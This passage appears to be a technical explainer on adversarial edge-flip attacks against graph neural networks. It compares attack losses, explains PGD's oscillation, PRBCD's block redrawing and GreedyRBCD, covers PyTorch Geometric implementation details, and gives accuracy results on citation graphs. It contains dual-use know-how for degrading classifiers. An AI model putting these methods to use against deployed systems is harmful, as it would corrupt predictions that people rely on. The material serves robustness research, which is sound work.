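Proposition 1 says that a loss with both properties can lead to the largest possible number of errors, under two assumptions:

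- Assumption 1: the attacked nodes are independent, because the parts of the graph that determine their predictions do not overlap.
- Assumption 2: the number of flips needed to change a node's prediction depends only on its margin, and increases with it.

The attacker takes the nodes in order of slope, most negative first, and changes their predictions one at a time until the budget runs out. Under these assumptions, no other plan with the same budget causes more errors.

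The proof is an exchange argument. By condition I, misclassified nodes have zero slope, so the attacker uses no budget on them. By condition II, ordering the remaining nodes by slope also orders them by margin and, by Assumption 2, by the budget needed to misclassify them. The attacker therefore always takes the remaining node that needs the least budget. Suppose an optimal plan leaves out some node q that the attacker chose and includes a node w that needs more budget. Replacing w with q gives the same number of errors without using more budget, since by Assumption 1 the swap doesn't affect the other nodes. Repeating such swaps turns the optimal plan into a list of the nodes that need the least budget, and the attacker's own list already contains as many of those as the total budget allows.

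For example, suppose that three correctly classified nodes would take 1, 2 and 5 flips to misclassify, and the budget is 4. An attacker who starts with the smallest margin causes two errors. Carlini–Wagner violates condition II, so an attacker who uses it might start with the most confidently classified node, use all four flips there and cause no errors. Cross-entropy violates condition I, so an attacker who uses it could put all four flips into a node that was already misclassified.

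Masked cross-entropy satisfies both conditions only when there are two classes. With three classes, a node with probabilities 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 has a margin of 0.02 and a slope of size 0.50. A node with probabilities 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275 is further from the boundary, with a margin of 0.175, but its slope is larger, at 0.55.

Both assumptions are simplifications. Assumption 1 is most plausible for a tiny budget on a very large graph. On Cora ML, the 399 flips of a 5% budget can directly change the edges of up to 798 of the 2,810 papers. Each paper has 5.7 neighbours on average, and a two-layer GCN's prediction for a paper depends on papers up to two steps away, so many of the affected regions overlap. In the five-paper example, a single new edge changed four scores.

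Assumption 2 leaves out a node's degree. If two papers have the same margin but one has two neighbours and the other has fifty, a new neighbour changes the average much less for the second. The assumption is needed only for the proof. Geisler and colleagues point out that a real attack still takes degree into account, because the gradient includes each flip's effect on the scores as well as the slope of the loss.

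They also state a version in which the number of edge flips needed to change a node's prediction only has to increase with its margin on average. On Cora ML with a two-layer GCN, they found that one flip was enough for each of the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins. This supports the idea that nodes near the boundary need few flips, and suggests that their exact order matters little when the budget is small, as long as the attacker avoids nodes that are already misclassified or are classified too confidently to change.

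### Why masked cross-entropy fails with PGD

Proposition 1 describes an attacker who finishes with one node before starting on the next. The greedy attack comes close to this, since it makes each flip in full and rarely reverses it. Once a node is misclassified, masked cross-entropy drops it from the loss, and the flips that caused the error stay in place.

PGD has no such guarantee, because its flips compete for the budget at every step. When the budget is full, the projection subtracts the same amount μ from every flip probability and clips the results, so the update is

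p ← clip(p + η∇f(p) − μ)

A flip keeps its probability only if its gradient makes up for the subtraction. With masked cross-entropy, a misclassified node contributes nothing to the gradient. If a flip affects only that node, its probability shrinks until the node is classified correctly again. Then the gradient returns, the probability rises and the cycle repeats.

In the five-paper example, the prediction for paper 1 changes at a flip probability of about 0.66. Suppose for simplicity that the gradient step adds 0.10 to this probability while paper 1 is classified correctly and nothing once it is misclassified, and that the projection always subtracts 0.04.

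| Step | Flip probability | Prediction for paper 1 | Change at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | right | +0.06 |
| 1 | 0.69 | wrong | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.65 | right | +0.06 |
| 3 | 0.71 | wrong | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.67 | wrong | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.63 | right | +0.06 |

Step 5 returns to the starting point, so the search never converges. The Carlini–Wagner loss has the same weakness, because its slope is also zero for misclassified nodes. When Geisler and colleagues used it to run PGD on PubMed, with the one-layer GCN and a 1% budget, accuracy began to oscillate around 70% after about 25 steps.

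They concluded that PGD should push nodes some distance past the decision boundary instead of stopping as soon as the prediction changes. This conclusion led to a second set of conditions.

Definition 2. A loss that encourages confident misclassification should satisfy:

- (A) L approaches a finite limit as ψ approaches −1.
- (B) ∂L/∂z_y at ψ₀ is less than ∂L/∂z_y at ψ₁, and both are negative, whenever 0 < ψ₀ < ψ₁ < 1 or −1 < ψ₁ < ψ₀ < 0.

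Condition A limits how much the attacker can gain from any one node, which rules out cross-entropy. Condition B makes the push strongest at the boundary and weaker on both sides, but never zero. The tanh margin has this shape. (With more than two classes, ψ and u can rank two nodes differently, so strictly speaking the tanh margin meets condition B for u rather than ψ.)

In the example, the tanh margin would keep adding to the new edge's flip probability after paper 1 was misclassified. The additions would shrink as the misclassification became more confident, and the flip probability would settle where they balanced the subtraction. The extra distance past the decision boundary should also help when PGD randomly draws actual edges from the probabilities, because a node that is only just misclassified on the fractional graph can easily become correctly classified again.

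### How much the loss changes the result

Geisler and colleagues tested all seven losses with both attacks. The table gives the accuracy of an undefended GCN after an attack with a 10% budget, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Loss | Cora ML, greedy | Cora ML, PGD | Citeseer, greedy | Citeseer, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| Margin | 69.6% | 73.3% | 60.0% | 63.4% |
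| Carlini–Wagner | 70.9% | 75.1% | 60.2% | 65.4% |
| Non-target cross-entropy | 73.1% | 76.9% | 62.8% | 66.3% |
| ELU margin | 69.3% | 74.2% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% | 57.4% | 64.1% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% | 56.9% | 59.4% |

On Cora ML, where the GCN's accuracy is 82.7% before the attack, switching from ordinary to masked cross-entropy roughly doubles the drop in accuracy from the greedy attack, from 9.1 to 18.6 percentage points. With PGD, masked cross-entropy does slightly worse than ordinary cross-entropy, as expected from the oscillation argument. The tanh margin is the only loss that improves on cross-entropy with PGD, increasing the drop from 10.7 to 16.5 points. In the greedy attack, it comes close to masked cross-entropy on Cora ML and is slightly ahead on Citeseer, so it is the safer choice for someone who wants to use one loss for every attack.

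The ranking of the attacks also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, PGD beats the greedy attack by 1.6 points on Cora ML, but the greedy attack wins by 2.1 points when each attack uses its best loss. Xu and colleagues reported a lead for PGD in experiments with cross-entropy and Carlini–Wagner, so their result doesn't establish that PGD is the better search method in general.

The results for the Carlini–Wagner loss are less consistent. Xu and colleagues found it about as strong as cross-entropy on Cora and 1.1 points stronger on Citeseer. In the table above, PGD is weaker with Carlini–Wagner than with cross-entropy on both datasets. The two teams used different data splits and budgets, and Xu and colleagues attacked predicted labels instead of the true ones, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

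The better losses help most, in relative terms, when the budget is small. The next table shows this for Cora ML.

| Attack and loss | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget | 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, cross-entropy | 81.4% | 77.1% | 73.6% | 66.0% |
| Greedy, masked cross-entropy | 79.5% | 71.3% | 64.1% | 50.9% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 81.5% | 76.7% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| PGD, tanh margin | 79.7% | 72.6% | 66.2% | 53.7% |

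At a 1% budget, PGD does 2.5 times as much damage with the tanh margin as with cross-entropy (3.0 points against 1.2). At 25% the ratio is only 1.4, because with enough flips even an attack that wastes some of them will reach most of the vulnerable nodes.

### Where the tanh margin falls short

The tanh margin gives very little weight to nodes classified with high confidence. At q_y = 0.99 in a two-class problem, its slope is about 0.0004, compared with 1 for the ELU margin. This reserves a small budget of edge flips for easier nodes, but an attacker with a large budget runs out of easy nodes and must then attack the confident ones. Geisler and colleagues suggest that this is why the ELU margin becomes particularly strong at large budgets.

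The budget at which this happens depends on the graph. On Cora ML with a 25% budget, PGD still lowers accuracy much further with the tanh margin (to 53.7%) than with the ELU margin (to 63.1%). On a citation graph with about 169,000 papers, the ELU margin is already slightly stronger at budgets above 7.5%. Only 29% of those papers are test nodes, but the budget is a percentage of all edges, so the attacker has several times as many edge flips per test node as on Cora ML. Geisler and colleagues consider budgets above 25% unrealistic for most applications.

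A different exception appears when the attacker computes the flips on an undefended GCN and then applies them to a defended model. One such defence is the Soft Median, which gives less weight to neighbours whose features lie far from the rest. When Geisler and colleagues transferred PGD's flips from a GCN to a Soft Median model on Cora ML, cross-entropy did more damage than the tanh margin:

| Model | Budget | Cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
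|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 10% | 72.0% | 66.2% |
| Soft Median model | 10% | 74.5% | 75.8% |
| Undefended GCN | 25% | 61.8% | 53.7% |
| Soft Median model | 25% | 68.4% | 71.6% |

A plausible explanation is that the tanh margin spreads the budget over many nodes, with just enough flips on each to change the GCN's prediction, and a more robust model may resist that many. Cross-entropy puts more flips on fewer nodes, and some of those nodes are still misclassified after the transfer. The reversal did not occur against two other defended models in the same experiment, Jaccard GCN and RGCN, where the tanh margin remained nearly 5 points stronger at a 10% budget.

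### Later proposals

Several later losses are close relatives of the tanh margin, although their formulas look different. Liu and colleagues cancel the factor 1/q_y by having the attacker maximise −q_y, which simply lowers the probability of the correct class. Mujkanovic and colleagues use either the tanh margin or the probability margin, −ψ, for their global attacks. With two classes,

q_y = ½(1 + tanh(u/2)) and ψ = tanh(u/2)

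so both alternatives are the tanh margin with u halved, apart from a constant and a scale factor. Halving u makes the curve wider. For the three nodes in the earlier example, the slopes of −q_y have sizes 0.09, 0.25 and 0.05. The misclassified node gets about a third of the weight of the node at the boundary, compared with a twentieth for the tanh margin.

Liu and colleagues tested their loss only in poisoning attacks. With a 5% budget, their method lowered the accuracy of a retrained GCN to 71.4% on Cora and 55.8% on Citeseer, compared with 75.8% and 60.4% for Meta-Self. But Meta-Self also uses a meta-gradient instead of an ordinary one, so the different loss may not explain the whole gap.

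The same curve turns up in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, from October 2026. In one of its benchmarks, each node has eleven yes-or-no labels, such as whether it belongs to a cycle of three transactions. There is no single correct class, so the usual margin doesn't apply. The attacker instead lowers the average of

σ((2y − 1)z)

over all nodes and labels. Here y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, z is the model's score for that label, and σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so it is the loss of Liu and colleagues applied to each label separately. For its money-laundering tests, where each transaction is either licit or illicit, the paper keeps the tanh margin. It does not compare the two losses with cross-entropy or with each other.

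Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, keep the existing losses but give each node a weight. Proposition 1 assumes that a node's margin determines how many flips it takes to change the prediction. Wang and colleagues estimate a node's resistance in another way, with a tool that defenders use to prove robustness. They make 200 noisy copies of the graph by randomly flipping 0.1% of the node pairs and count how often the model still classifies the node correctly. From this count they calculate K, the number of flips that a majority vote over such noisy graphs provably withstands. The node's loss then gets the weight

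w = 1/(1 + e^(aK))

With a = 1, a node has a weight of 0.5 at K = 0 and 0.007 at K = 5. PGD runs for 100 steps and updates the weights every ten.

With a 20% budget on Cora, adding the weights to PGD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 71% to 66% with cross-entropy and from 74% to 70% with Carlini–Wagner. Weights based on node degree lowered it only to 70% and 72%, and random weights made the attack weaker than using no weights. K is therefore a better basis for the weights than degree. But the guarantee applies only to nodes that the majority vote classifies correctly, so it can't guide the weighting of nodes that are already misclassified, where cross-entropy wastes the most budget. Wang and colleagues did not include the tanh margin in their comparison, although it avoids this waste without any noisy copies.

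The focal loss goes in the opposite direction. Aburidi and Marcia, in *Adversarial Attack and Training for Graph Convolutional Networks using Focal Loss-Projected Momentum*, borrow it from the training of classifiers, where it makes the model concentrate on difficult examples. Up to a constant factor, the formula for one node is

−(1 − q_y)^γ log q_y

where γ controls how strongly the loss ignores nodes that the model gets confidently right. (The paper presents this as a quantity to minimise, which would improve the model's predictions. An attacker has to maximise it.) In training, the difficult examples are the ones that the model gets wrong. In an attack, they are the nodes where further flips achieve nothing. With γ = 2, the slopes for the three example nodes have sizes 1.10, 0.22 and 0.0004. The misclassified node now has about five times the weight of the node near the boundary, while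 with cross-entropy it has twice the weight.

Aburidi and Marcia nevertheless report a stronger attack. Their version of PGD also uses momentum, so each step follows a running average of recent gradients instead of only the latest one. The table gives the percentage of nodes that a GCN misclassified after an attack with a 10% budget.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 25.5% |
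| PGD with Carlini–Wagner | 17.4% | 26.0% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 21.2% | 27.4% |
| Focal loss with momentum | 22.9% | 27.7% |

The improvement over cross-entropy is 1.7 points on Cora and 0.3 on Citeseer. It could come entirely from the momentum, because the experiment changed the loss and the optimiser together. The baselines also look weak. PGD with cross-entropy added 4.4 points to the error rate on Cora in this experiment, while Xu and colleagues added 9.8 points with half the budget, although on a different data split. A test of the focal loss alone would have to use the same optimiser for every loss and also compare it with the tanh margin.

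## How does PRBCD avoid searching every possible edge at once?

PGD stores and updates a flip probability for every pair of nodes. Cora ML has 3.95 million pairs, which is manageable, but arXiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, has 14.3 billion. PRBCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent) works on a random subset of the pairs, called a block. After each step, it keeps the most promising flips and replaces the rest of the block with new random pairs. The memory it needs beyond the model's own depends on the block's size, not on the number of pairs in the graph.

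### Coordinate descent

Coordinate descent minimises a function of many variables by changing one variable at a time while the others stay fixed. For example, to minimise (x − 1)² + (x − y)² starting from x = y = 0, it first sets x to 0.5, the best value when y = 0, and then sets y to 0.5, the best value when x = 0.5. The next round brings both to 0.75, and further rounds approach the solution, x = y = 1. Block coordinate descent changes a group of variables at each step instead of a single one.

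The rule for choosing the next variable matters. Nesterov (2010), in *Efficiency of coordinate descent methods on huge-scale optimization problems*, which became a journal article in 2012, points out that a fixed cycle makes convergence hard to prove. Picking the variable with the steepest slope requires the whole gradient, and anyone who has that might as well use it. Nesterov instead divided the variables into fixed blocks and chose one at random at each step. For smooth convex functions, the expected gap to the minimum after k steps with N equally likely blocks is at most

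2NR² / (k + 4)

where R is the largest (suitably scaled) distance to a solution from any point that is at least as good as the starting point. In one test, the method solved a web-ranking problem on a random graph of about a million nodes in roughly four minutes on a 1.6 GHz Pentium 4.

This method saves computation but not storage, because each block's variables keep their new values after its turn ends, and all of them must be stored. Geisler and colleagues note that applying it directly to edge flips would still require storing up to n² values for a graph with n nodes. Many of those values would soon be above zero, and the model would have to process each one as a fractional edge.

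Nesterov's proof would not apply to such an attack anyway, because the loss of a neural network is not convex and the budget applies to all the pairs jointly. Nesterov's version for constrained problems assumes that each block has its own constraint. *Iteration complexity of randomized block-coordinate descent methods for minimizing a composite function* (Richtárik and Takáč, 2011) extended the theory to functions with a non-smooth part, but that part must also separate by block. The rule that each flip probability lies between 0 and 1 separates in this way, but the budget does not.

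A method that changes one variable at a time can get stuck, even with a budget of one flip. Suppose the first node pair has a flip probability of 1 and the second has 0, but flipping the second pair instead would do more damage. Raising the second probability alone would exceed the budget, and lowering the first alone would weaken the attack, so the method would have to change both together.

### A small budget means mostly zeros

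On the arXiv graph, a 5% budget allows 58,312 flips, or one for every 246,000 node pairs. Almost every pair therefore ends with a flip probability of zero, which needs no storage because the pair is unchanged. So PRBCD fixes the flip probability of every pair outside the current block at zero.

That only works if useful flips stay in the block. PRBCD therefore carries the pairs with the highest flip probabilities over to the next step, instead of replacing the whole block at random as Nesterov's method would. Geisler and colleagues describe this as survival of the fittest. It also removes the deadlock in the two-flip example. Every flip with a probability above zero is in the block together with the new pairs, so the projection can move budget from an old flip to a new one.

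### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a budget Δ, a block size b, a number of steps with redrawing and a number of steps without. Geisler and colleagues use 400 steps with redrawing and 100 without in their main experiments, and a block of 10 million pairs on arXiv. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Draw b pairs of nodes at random and give each a flip probability p of 0.
2. Add these probabilities to the graph as fractional edges, as in PGD. The rest of the graph stays the same. Run the model on the result.
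3. Compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the probabilities in the block only, and move each one uphill.
4. Project the block onto the budget, exactly as in PGD.
5. Remove every pair whose probability is now 0. If that empties less than half of the block, also remove the pairs with the lowest probabilities until half of it is empty. Fill the gaps with new random pairs at p = 0, and return to step 2.
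6. When the steps with redrawing run out, go back to the block and probabilities that gave the highest loss. Fine-tune them by repeating steps 2 to 4 with a shrinking step size.
7. Take the best result from the whole run and draw the final edges as in PGD, trying the Δ most probable pairs first.

The model still has to run on the whole graph at every step, but that graph is sparse. It has at most m + b edges, where m is the original number of edges, instead of a possible edge between every two nodes.

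A block of six pairs and a budget of two flips show how the redrawing works. The table follows two steps with made-up gradients.

| Pair | Step 1, after gradient | Step 1, after projection | Step 2, after gradient | Step 2, after projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | stays |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | stays |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | leaves after step 2 |
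| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | | | leaves after step 1 |
| E | −0.2 | 0 | | | leaves after step 1 |
| F | 0.1 | 0 | | | leaves after step 1 |
| G | | | 0.8 | 0.6 | joins at step 2 and stays |
| H | | | −0.3 | 0 | joins at step 2 and leaves |
| I | | | 0.2 | 0 | joins at step 2 and leaves |

In step 1, the projection subtracts 0.1 and leaves four pairs above zero. That is more than half of the block, so PRBCD drops D along with E and F, even though D's probability is 0.2. In step 2, three new pairs start from zero, and G jumps to 0.8 because its slope is steep. The projection then subtracts 0.2, which again leaves four pairs above zero. Only three can stay, so PRBCD drops C, the lowest of the four.

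A new pair starts at zero and has only one gradient step to gain enough to stay above zero after the projection. If η is the step size and μ is the amount that the projection subtracts, the pair's slope must be greater than μ/η. An older pair can last for a while with a smaller slope because it still has value from earlier steps. For example, B gained nothing in step 2, but it only fell from 0.6 to 0.4.

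A pair dropped from the block can return if a later random draw picks it, but its weight restarts from zero. On Cora ML, with a block of a million pairs, this happens within a few steps. On arXiv, each draw has less than a one in a thousand chance of bringing back a particular pair, so most dropped pairs never return.

The block must hold more than Δ pairs, or the attack could not use its whole budget. In practice it should hold at least 2Δ, because each redraw keeps at most half of the block. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* sets a similar condition for its version of PRBCD, which rewires edges to different nodes. This version draws a set of edges, then a set of candidate nodes for each edge. The set sizes do not depend on the size of the graph, and the set of edges must contain at least Δ.

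### PGD as a special case

If the block holds every pair, nothing is left to redraw, so steps 1 and 5 have no effect and the remaining steps are PGD. Geisler and colleagues implement PGD this way.

If instead the block is smaller but never changes, the attack is PGD on a random sample of the pairs. Redrawing lets PRBCD reach flips outside its first sample.

### From pseudocode to software

Whether the attack works on a real computer depends on several details that the pseudocode covers briefly or leaves out. *Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.nn.models.rbcd_attack* shows how PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library, handles them.

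**Numbering the pairs.** Listing all 14.3 billion pairs in order to draw from them would defeat the purpose. In an undirected graph the pair (i, j) is the same as (j, i), so the code uses only the part of the adjacency matrix above the diagonal, which also rules out links from a node to itself. With nodes numbered from 0 and i < j, the pair (i, j) has the number

k = i·n − i(i + 1)/2 + (j − i − 1)

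The code draws random whole numbers and uses a formula to convert each one into a pair of nodes. In the five-paper example, number 3 stands for papers 1 and 5, which are nodes 0 and 4 when counting from zero. For a directed graph, the code draws from all n² positions and discards self-links.

The pseudocode draws pairs without replacement, so no pair appears twice. Geisler and colleagues found this slow on GPUs when memory is limited to the size of the block. Their implementation instead draws with replacement and deletes the duplicates, as does PyTorch Geometric. This makes the block smaller than requested. On arXiv, a draw of 10 million pairs loses about 3,500. On Cora ML, a draw of one million loses about 12%, because there are fewer than four million pairs to draw from.

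The pseudocode starts every flip probability at 0, but the code uses 0.0000001. One reason is that some sparse matrix operations delete zero entries, and the attack would then get no gradient for those node pairs.

The tiny value is also needed to handle removals correctly. PyTorch Geometric adds each flip probability p to the weight already in the graph. With p = 0.3, an absent edge correctly gets 0 + 0.3 = 0.3, but an existing edge gets 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. The code therefore replaces any weight w above 1 with 2 − w, here 0.7. If p were exactly 0, an existing edge would have a weight of exactly 1, so the code would skip this replacement and the edge's gradient would have the wrong sign. The tiny value prevents this by lifting the weight just above 1. Even in a block of 10 million pairs, the tiny values add up to only one flip.

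Geisler and colleagues scale the step size with the budget and adjust it for the share of the matrix that the block covers. PyTorch Geometric's documentation mentions a correction for block size, but the code only multiplies a base value by the budget divided by the number of nodes. Anyone who changes the block size may therefore have to retune the base value. With the default base value of 1,000, a budget of 399 flips on Cora ML gives a step size of 142, which falls to a fifth of that during fine-tuning.

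According to the example script for this code, as distributed by Debian, the step size is one of the most important settings, and it is best to choose a value that uses up the budget within a few steps. A high value is also said to reduce the gap between the fractional graph and the final one. This is presumably because large steps push the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

PyTorch Geometric also differs from the original experiments in its defaults:

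| Setting | Geisler and colleagues | PyTorch Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with redrawing | 400 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning steps | 100 | 25 |
| Attack loss | tanh margin | probability margin |
| Choice of the best step | highest loss | highest loss after flipping the Δ most probable pairs |
| Block size | 1 million to 10 million | no default |

PyTorch Geometric's way of choosing the best step is arguably an improvement, because it measures the loss on a graph where every edge is either present or absent. A graph with fractional edges can have a high loss that disappears once those edges are made discrete. This check requires one extra run of the model per step.

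The early stopping option controls whether the code keeps track of the best step. In version 2.7.0, switching it off also skips the redrawing, because the function ends before it reaches that part. The attack then keeps its first random block for the whole run without any warning. All PRBCD attacks in the same program share this setting, so switching it off for one switches it off for the others.

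GraphSlim, another software library, adapts the original code and keeps the rule that at most half of the block survives. It replaces the plain gradient step with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each variable's step according to its recent gradients. But the code creates a new Adam optimiser after every redraw, and Adam's first step is almost the same size for every variable (0.1 by default) unless the gradient is extremely small. A new pair's probability therefore depends on whether its gradient is positive but hardly on how large it is, which leaves little basis for choosing among the new pairs. Results from different PRBCD implementations are therefore not automatically comparable.

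### How many pairs does the search cover?

On arXiv, a block of 10 million pairs holds about 0.07% of the 14.3 billion possible pairs. If all 400 blocks were drawn entirely anew, they would be expected to cover about 24% of the pairs, compared with 28% if no pair were ever repeated. If each redraw replaces only half of the block, the expected share falls to 13%.

The next table gives the same calculation for four graphs, using the block sizes from Geisler and colleagues. The largest graph, Products, has 2.4 million nodes. The last two columns show the expected coverage after 400 blocks, which depends on how much of the block each redraw replaces. All the figures are for undirected graphs. A directed graph has twice as many possible edges, so a block of the same size covers half as large a share of them.

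| Graph | Pairs | Block size | One block | 400 blocks, half replaced | 400 blocks, all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 3.95 million | 1 million | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| PubMed | 194 million | 2.5 million | 1.3% | 92% | 99% |
| arXiv | 14.3 billion | 10 million | 0.07% | 13% | 24% |
| Products | 3.0 trillion | 10 million | 0.0003% | 0.07% | 0.13% |

Over the course of an attack, PRBCD considers nearly every node pair on the two small graphs but only a minority of pairs on the two large ones, arXiv and Products. Covering every pair would take at least 1,434 blocks on arXiv and about 300,000 on Products. With a fixed block size, this number grows with the square of the number of nodes, so full coverage would replace the quadratic memory use that PRBCD avoids with quadratic running time.

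### Why partial coverage can be enough

An attack does not have to test every edge, because many flips are nearly interchangeable. In a citation graph, an attacker who wants to change the prediction for one paper can link it to any of thousands of papers on other topics, and many of these links would work about equally well. Geisler and colleagues support the same claim by pointing to DICE, which picks edges at random and still has some effect, but this is weak support because DICE does so little damage.

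A block of 10 million pairs on arXiv contains an average of 118 possible new neighbours for each paper. If only 1% of papers would make a suitable neighbour, one block has a 69% chance of including at least one. Over 400 independently sampled blocks, each paper gets about 41,000 different candidates out of 169,342, and the best of these would rank, on average, about fourth among all possible neighbours. On Products, each node gets only about 3,300 candidates out of 2.4 million, but the best would still rank around 750th, in the top 0.03%.

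These ranks are optimistic, because a flip's value changes during the attack and a good candidate may be sampled when its slope is small. They still explain how the attack can be strong while covering so few of the possible edges. On Products, changing roughly 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, about the level of a neural network that ignores the edges.

The argument is weaker for removals. A paper in the arXiv graph has about 14 edges on average, so there are few substitutes if the most useful one to remove is never drawn. Existing edges are also so rare among the pairs that a block of 10 million pairs contains only about 800 of the 1.17 million edges, and at least three quarters of all edges never enter any of the 400 blocks. Random drawing therefore favours additions on large graphs. This may not weaken the attack much, since most of the flips in Zügner and Günnemann's poisoning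 attack on Cora ML were also additions. Flips that would change several predictions at once may also have few substitutes.

### Experiments with the block size

Geisler and colleagues tested the effect of block size using the tanh margin, a 10% budget, 50 steps with redrawing and 250 of fine-tuning. They repeated each attack with five random seeds. On small graphs, PRBCD did about as well as PGD over a wide range of block sizes, and sometimes better. In their main comparison on Cora ML, also with a 10% budget, PRBCD lowered a GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, while PGD lowered it to 66.2%. PRBCD can do better despite searching fewer pairs at a time because neither attack is guaranteed to find the best solution. Repeatedly drawing new pairs may help PRBCD leave a local optimum where PGD would stay, although the experiment does not test this.

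On larger graphs the block size mattered more. In a second test, Geisler and colleagues varied the block size and the number of steps but kept their product constant, so runs with smaller blocks had more steps. They report that additional steps can make the attack stronger, and conclude that PRBCD keeps the harmful edges when it redraws the block. If redrawing regularly discarded those edges, additional steps would help little.

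Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, varied the block size in evasion attacks, poisoning attacks and combinations of the two. Each attack on a GCN had 125 steps and a 5% budget. Very small blocks weakened the attacks, and larger blocks helped less and less once the search could cover a large part of the adjacency matrix. The graphs had at most 19,717 nodes, so the gains may level off at a different block size on arXiv or Products, where the search covers a much smaller share of the matrix.

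PRBCD isn't guaranteed to find the best possible attack, or even to come within a known distance of it. An attacker can check whether the block was too small by rerunning the attack with a larger block or more steps. If accuracy falls noticeably further, the first result understated the damage. A stronger attack may still exist even without a further drop, because both runs can stop at a local optimum.

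## When is it enough to flip edges greedily?

PRBCD repeatedly updates its flip probabilities, projects them onto the budget and selects which ones to carry over. GreedyRBCD, which Geisler and colleagues introduced alongside it, instead draws a random block of node pairs, flips the most promising ones outright and moves on to a new block. In their experiments on an undefended GCN, GreedyRBCD is slightly stronger than PRBCD when the budget is small. It is weaker when the budget allows several flips per target node, and on models where the gradient predicts the effect of a flip less accurately.

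### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a budget Δ, a block size b and a number of steps E. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Divide the budget over the steps. Geisler and colleagues divide it evenly, so each step makes about Δ/E flips.
2. Draw b pairs of nodes at random.
3. Run the model on the current graph and compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to each pair's flip probability, at p = 0.
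4. Flip the Δ/E pairs with the highest gradients, in full.
5. Discard the whole block, draw a new one and return to step 3, until the budget runs out.

With 500 steps and a 10% budget, GreedyRBCD flips one or two edges per step on Cora ML. On arXiv, it flips 233 per step from a block of 10 million pairs, or one candidate in 43,000.

Unlike the older greedy gradient attack, GreedyRBCD considers a random block of node pairs instead of every pair, and it can make many flips after a single gradient computation. Neither shortcut seems to weaken the attack on small graphs. On Cora ML with a 10% budget and masked cross-entropy for both attacks, GreedyRBCD lowered a GCN's accuracy to 62.2%, compared with 64.1% for the older attack, even though each block held less than a quarter of the pairs.

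GreedyRBCD has fewer settings than PRBCD and needs no step size. It also needs no projection, because the schedule fixes the number of flips in advance, and no random draw at the end, because every edge is always either present or absent. Its block can be smaller, since it has to hold only Δ/E pairs, while PRBCD's has to hold more than Δ. With only Δ/E pairs, however, GreedyRBCD would flip every pair it drew, whatever the gradient, so a useful block must be much larger. Geisler and colleagues gave both attacks the same block sizes to make the results comparable.

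GreedyRBCD's main drawback is that it rarely undoes a flip. It can only do so if a later block contains the same pair and the pair's gradient is then among the highest. On arXiv, a pair flipped in the first step has about a 29% chance of appearing in any of the 499 later blocks. Undoing a flip also uses another scheduled flip, whereas PRBCD can lower a flip probability and use the freed budget elsewhere.

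Making several flips from one gradient is also risky because the gradient doesn't account for how the flips affect each other. In the five-paper example, linking papers 1 and 5 lowers paper 1's score from 0.30 to −0.10, while removing the edge between papers 1 and 2 lowers it only from 0.30 to 0.20. But if the new link is already there, the same removal lowers the score from −0.10 to −0.31, about twice as much. An attacker who ranks both flips beforehand misses this, but could notice it by recomputing the gradient between them. Flips can also be redundant. All the new links to a node near the decision boundary tend to have high gradients, so a single step may give that node three false neighbours when one would have been enough.

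### GreedyRBCD against PRBCD on an undefended GCN

The table gives a GCN's accuracy after each attack with a 10% budget. The second column gives the number of flips per test node, where the test nodes are the nodes under attack.

| Graph | Flips per target node | GreedyRBCD | PRBCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 0.3 | 62.2% | 64.5% |
| Citeseer | 0.2 | 55.0% | 56.8% |
| PubMed | 0.2 | 59.2% | 62.0% |
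| arXiv | 2.4 | 29.2% | 23.5% |
| Products | 2.8 | 53.8% | 46.5% |

GreedyRBCD leads by about 2 to 3 points on the three smaller graphs and trails by 6 to 7 points on the two large ones. The attacker also gets about ten times as many flips per target on the large graphs, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

Results for other budgets suggest that the number of flips per target matters. On Cora ML, the two attacks are almost level at a 25% budget (47.5% for GreedyRBCD and 47.8% for PRBCD), which is about 0.8 flips per target. At a 50% budget, or 1.6 flips per target, PRBCD is ahead (33.3% for GreedyRBCD and 30.9% for PRBCD). On arXiv, halving the budget to 5% shrinks PRBCD's lead from 5.7 points to 1.0.

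A plausible explanation is that an attacker with few flips mostly needs to find nodes whose predictions a single flip can change, and a greedy ranking does this well. An attacker with more flips than such nodes has to move on to nodes that need several flips. Choosing flips jointly and undoing unnecessary ones then matter more.

The number of flips per step may also matter, since GreedyRBCD makes about 12,000 flips from each gradient on Products. But it can't be the whole explanation, because GreedyRBCD makes about nine flips per step on PubMed, where it leads, and eight on Cora ML at a 50% budget, where it trails. The attacks also used different losses (masked cross-entropy for GreedyRBCD and the tanh margin for PRBCD), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

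### Where the greedy attack falls behind

Geisler and colleagues also attacked two other models, using each model's own gradient. The first, GDC (graph diffusion convolution), replaces each node's edges with weighted links to the nodes that a random walk from it visits most often. The second combines GDC with the Soft Median defence. The table shows accuracy on Cora ML. The GCN figures differ slightly from those above because they come from separate runs.

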